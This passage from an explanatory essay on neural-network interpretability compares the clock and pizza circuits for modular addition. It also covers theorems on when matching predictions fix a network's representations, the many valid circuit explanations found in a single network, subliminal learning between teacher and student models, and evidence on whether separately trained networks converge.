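The network with fixed attention averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77), at 252 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name *pizza*.

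To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), one version computes

( |x| − |y| , ( |x + y| − |x − y| ) / √2 )

For the midpoint of 3 and 4, this gives (−0.52, 0.35), at 146 degrees, close to the 144 degrees of the answer, 2. Neurons that turn negative sums into zero can easily compute absolute values, since |x| is the sum of one neuron's response to x and another's response to −x. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this calculation in real networks.

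The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. Its scores shrink as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, where the slices meet. These are the ideal scores for the right answer when the sum is 2 modulo 5:

| Sum | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Modulo 59, the score can fall to 0.03 for two numbers on almost opposite sides of the circle. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. It got 91.4 per cent right with three circles and 100 per cent with all six.

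This weakness also helped tell the algorithms apart. In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, while in the clock network it hardly did. A second test compared how small changes to each input's embedding would affect a score. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects should be the same. The cosine similarity between the effects was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

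Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the standard attention a network had, from none to all. Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, those with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with more mostly learned the clock. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock came at a higher level of attention. The training data were the same throughout, so the difference in algorithms came from the design of the networks.

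Many networks learned neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of the transformers with two to four layers, met a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

### Two algorithms or one

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the earlier finding that each first-layer neuron roughly adds a wave in the first input to a wave in the second:

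cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are the neuron's learned shifts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a group of such neurons can represent the inputs in only two ways. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the group represents the inputs as the pizza's disc. If the shifts are independent, it represents them as a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records both angles separately. The same assumptions rule out the clock's circle at this stage.

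Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one of its circles, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, measures of this kind barely distinguished those with standard attention from those with fixed attention. The team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

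*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, describes what the circuits have in common as an approximate *Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each circle provides similar information. In one pizza network, neurons that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Combining several such patterns identifies the answer.

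This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, but it does not show that the data determine the representation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and these learned the torus. The disc is a projection of the torus, made by adding matching coordinates, and the researchers suggest that networks may always learn one universal shape or a projection of it. But unlike a rotation, this projection cannot be undone by a linear step, because it reduces the torus's four coordinates to two. The similarity of the discs also does not explain the difference in Zhong and colleagues' second test. The table of sums seems to lead networks to a general method, combining several waves, while their design and starting weights influence how they carry it out.

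### When equal predictions fix the representation

For a network's final layer there is a mathematical answer. Let f(x) be the final activation for the context x, and let g(y) be the unembedding's list for the token y. The score of y is the dot product f(x) · g(y). An invertible matrix A can change both lists without changing any score:

(A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x) · g(y)

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. Take f(x) = (3, 2) and g(y) = (1, 4), with a score of 11. If A turns (p, q) into (p + q, q), then A⁻ᵀ turns (p, q) into (p, q − p). The new lists are (5, 2) and (1, 3), and the score is still 11.

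Geoffrey Roeder and others proved that, under one condition, this is the only freedom left. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give the theorem and its proof, which is short. Choose a reference token y₀. For any other token,

log( p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ) = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

Suppose f(x) has 768 entries. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for 768 tokens are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, these equations determine f(x). A second network of the same width with identical probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so the same matrix must relate its final activations to the first network's in every context. The *diversity condition* requires enough independent differences and enough independent activations. Nielsen and colleagues think GPT-2 easily satisfies it, because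 its vocabulary has many more tokens than its activations have entries.

Final activations are then determined up to a linear map, so any linear probe that works on one network has an exact counterpart for the other. Lengths and angles can still differ, because a linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow networks of different widths. If all the unembedding differences lie in one plane, for example, the part of the activation perpendicular to that plane never affects a score and can be anything. The theorem then applies only to the parts that affect the scores. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns occur either in all networks with a given next-token distribution or in none of them. This helps explain why such patterns are so common, but the result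 applies only to networks that make exactly the same predictions.

### Nearly equal predictions and earlier layers

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and a small difference is enough to break the guarantee. For example, two classifiers could each have two-number activations and the same four labels, arranged around a circle. The order is "cat", "dog", "ship", "truck" in the first classifier and "cat", "ship", "dog", "truck" in the second. Each activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding, which has length 10. Both classifiers then give the right label a probability of 99.99 per cent.

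The two networks' predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01 per cent. The usual measure of such differences is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra loss from using one network's probabilities to predict text drawn from the other's. Here it is only about 0.0005. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because "cat" is opposite "ship" in the first and opposite "dog" in the second.

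Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the divergence is. In their simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between the two sets of activations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers from different random starts, with activations of only two numbers. In one classifier, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another they lay between those for cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a large divergence of 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it is weaker evidence about networks whose predictions are nearly identical. Language models also use far more than two numbers, and wider networks learned more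 similar representations in another of the paper's experiments.

Language probably constrains representations more than these examples do, since many contexts have several likely continuations and a good network has to get their relative probabilities right. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks must have similar representations if they also agree closely on the log-probabilities of unlikely labels. But this guarantee is informative only when their measure of the distance between the networks is less than 1/(2M), where M is the number of entries in the activation. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, the limit is about 0.00065.

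Everything so far concerns the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers, but they have to assume that the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. Suppose later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two networks with the same outputs then have the same earlier activations, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

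√(2L + L²)

The error is zero if L is zero, but the square root is already 0.46 when L is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test, though some common training techniques make networks more likely to satisfy it.

The theory should fail for modular addition. Each answer modulo 59 has 59 pairs of inputs, and a network that gives all 59 the same prediction has to bring their activations together by the last layer. The distances between them shrink to almost zero, which makes L very large and the bound useless. The theory therefore can't distinguish between the clock and pizza circuits, which differ in how they bring those pairs together.

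### Many valid circuits in one network

Comparing circuits across networks assumes that researchers can identify the circuit in each one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption on XOR, which is addition modulo 2. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could examine every possible circuit.

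They found 85 different parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A". When they started from two candidate formulas instead, 159 ways of matching a formula to the network passed every intervention test, including some for each formula.

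All these explanations, including the 85 circuits, describe a single trained network, not different networks trained on the same data. They show that the usual tests can't single out one explanation. Some of the variety is minor, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra neuron. But the problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

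The same difficulty arises in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence of tokens, the task that induction heads perform. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training corpus. For each model, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on prompts from each band and three times on prompts from a mixture of the bands, which produced 75 circuits.

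The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this doesn't show that the models had separate circuits for common and rare tokens. Connections found with one band also worked on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations could also be swapped between bands. Repeated searches on the same band gave different circuits too, so the search apparently selects somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

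As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their method detected the difference. But they changed only the prompts, not the training text, so their result is about how researchers recognise a circuit and doesn't show what a corpus with different token frequencies would produce.

Other tasks do seem to involve more than one mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared variants of the same task in three models. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must say what one box contains. A circuit found with questions about the first object recovered 93 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on such questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks, the paper compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs,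 each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant, in 86 only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Both circuits worked in all nine pairs for copying sequences, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues.

A difference in wiring between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that they compute differently. The evidence is stronger for the clock and the pizza, because Zhong and colleagues compared how the networks' scores respond to their inputs.

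### Subliminal learning

Two networks can also learn different things from the same new text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. A "teacher" model biased towards an animal, such as owls, generates sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that is not a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, but Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

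An invented network with two weights, u and v, illustrates why the starting point could matter. Its output on number prompts is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 2, so its output on numbers rises from 2 to 3. A student that also starts at (1, 1) learns to output 3 by raising both weights equally, to 1.5. It gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls, though it saw only numbers. Another student's preference for owls might depend on a weight that number prompts don't use. That student would match the numbers equally well without any change in its preference.

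Tang and colleagues tested what the teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia models that differ in starting weights or training data order, and OLMo models that differ in starting weights or corpus. The table gives the proportion of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did and, among those students, the median rise in that animal's probability, in percentage points.

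| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer can thus occur without shared starting weights, contrary to what the results of Cloud and colleagues had suggested, but it is much stronger within the same model. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. Sharing the starting weights mattered more than sharing the data order in Pythia, while in OLMo sharing the corpus seemed to matter at least as much as sharing the weights. What a student learns from the numbers therefore depends on its whole history, including its earlier training text.

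Token frequencies alone can pass on some of the teacher's preference for an animal that the text never mentions. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer within the same model remained, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, so the size of the effect depends on the network.

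The training method also affects what a model learns from the same data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for cats. A copy named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when every weight could change, and 87 per cent of the time when it was trained through the smallest possible low-rank adapter (LoRA), which restricts each weight matrix to a very simple change.

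Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that LoRA adapters cause the effect, because it vanished without them and was strongest with medium-sized ones. Feng and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with the smallest adapters once they tuned the learning rate for each size. They attribute the effect to a preference for simple changes, which penalties on large weights also encourage. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia without any adapter.

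Some attempts at transfer between model families fail completely. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student from another family, Nemotron, trained on those answers. The student scored 9.5 per cent at counting letters, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control and 9.8 per cent for the untrained model.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

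Despite these differences, separately trained networks often look alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Nelson and colleagues start from the same observation, and Nielsen and colleagues note that learned representations often seem robust to changes in dataset, architecture and training method. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite studies that found recurring circuits too, including a consistent circuit for one grammatical task in Pythia models of different sizes and, in several model families, attention heads that produce the next item in a series.

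The strength of this evidence depends partly on how one measures similarity. Under some common measures, any linear map between two sets of activations is ignored, so a circle and a long ellipse count as identical. Some researchers argue that a measure should ignore only rotations and overall scaling, which would distinguish the two shapes. Nielsen and colleagues regard the choice of measure as an open question.

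Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence about the world than the hypothesis requires. Nelson and colleagues distinguish networks that reach the same representation in every training run from networks that recover the real variables behind the data. Consistent representations don't imply that networks have recovered those variables, because networks trained on similar text can share its distortions. Similar final activations are even less surprising, because the theorem about f(x) and g(y) gives us reason to expect them as networks' predictions become closely matched, including on unlikely tokens, whatever the earlier layers do.

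Subliminal learning is evidence against the strongest form of convergence, in which separately trained models differ only by a rotation. Under plain gradient descent, a network and a rotated copy of it would learn the same thing from the same numbers (the Adam optimizer breaks this symmetry somewhat). Numbers generated by a teacher model should therefore affect separately trained models about equally, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments they usually did not.

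The two kinds of evidence may concern different parts of a network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that subliminal learning relies on internal links that training on similar data does not produce by itself, so networks share them only if they start out alike. Ordinary text contains a lot of information about which months are close together but almost none about which three-digit numbers go with owls. Separately trained networks would then represent the months similarly but link numbers to owls differently.
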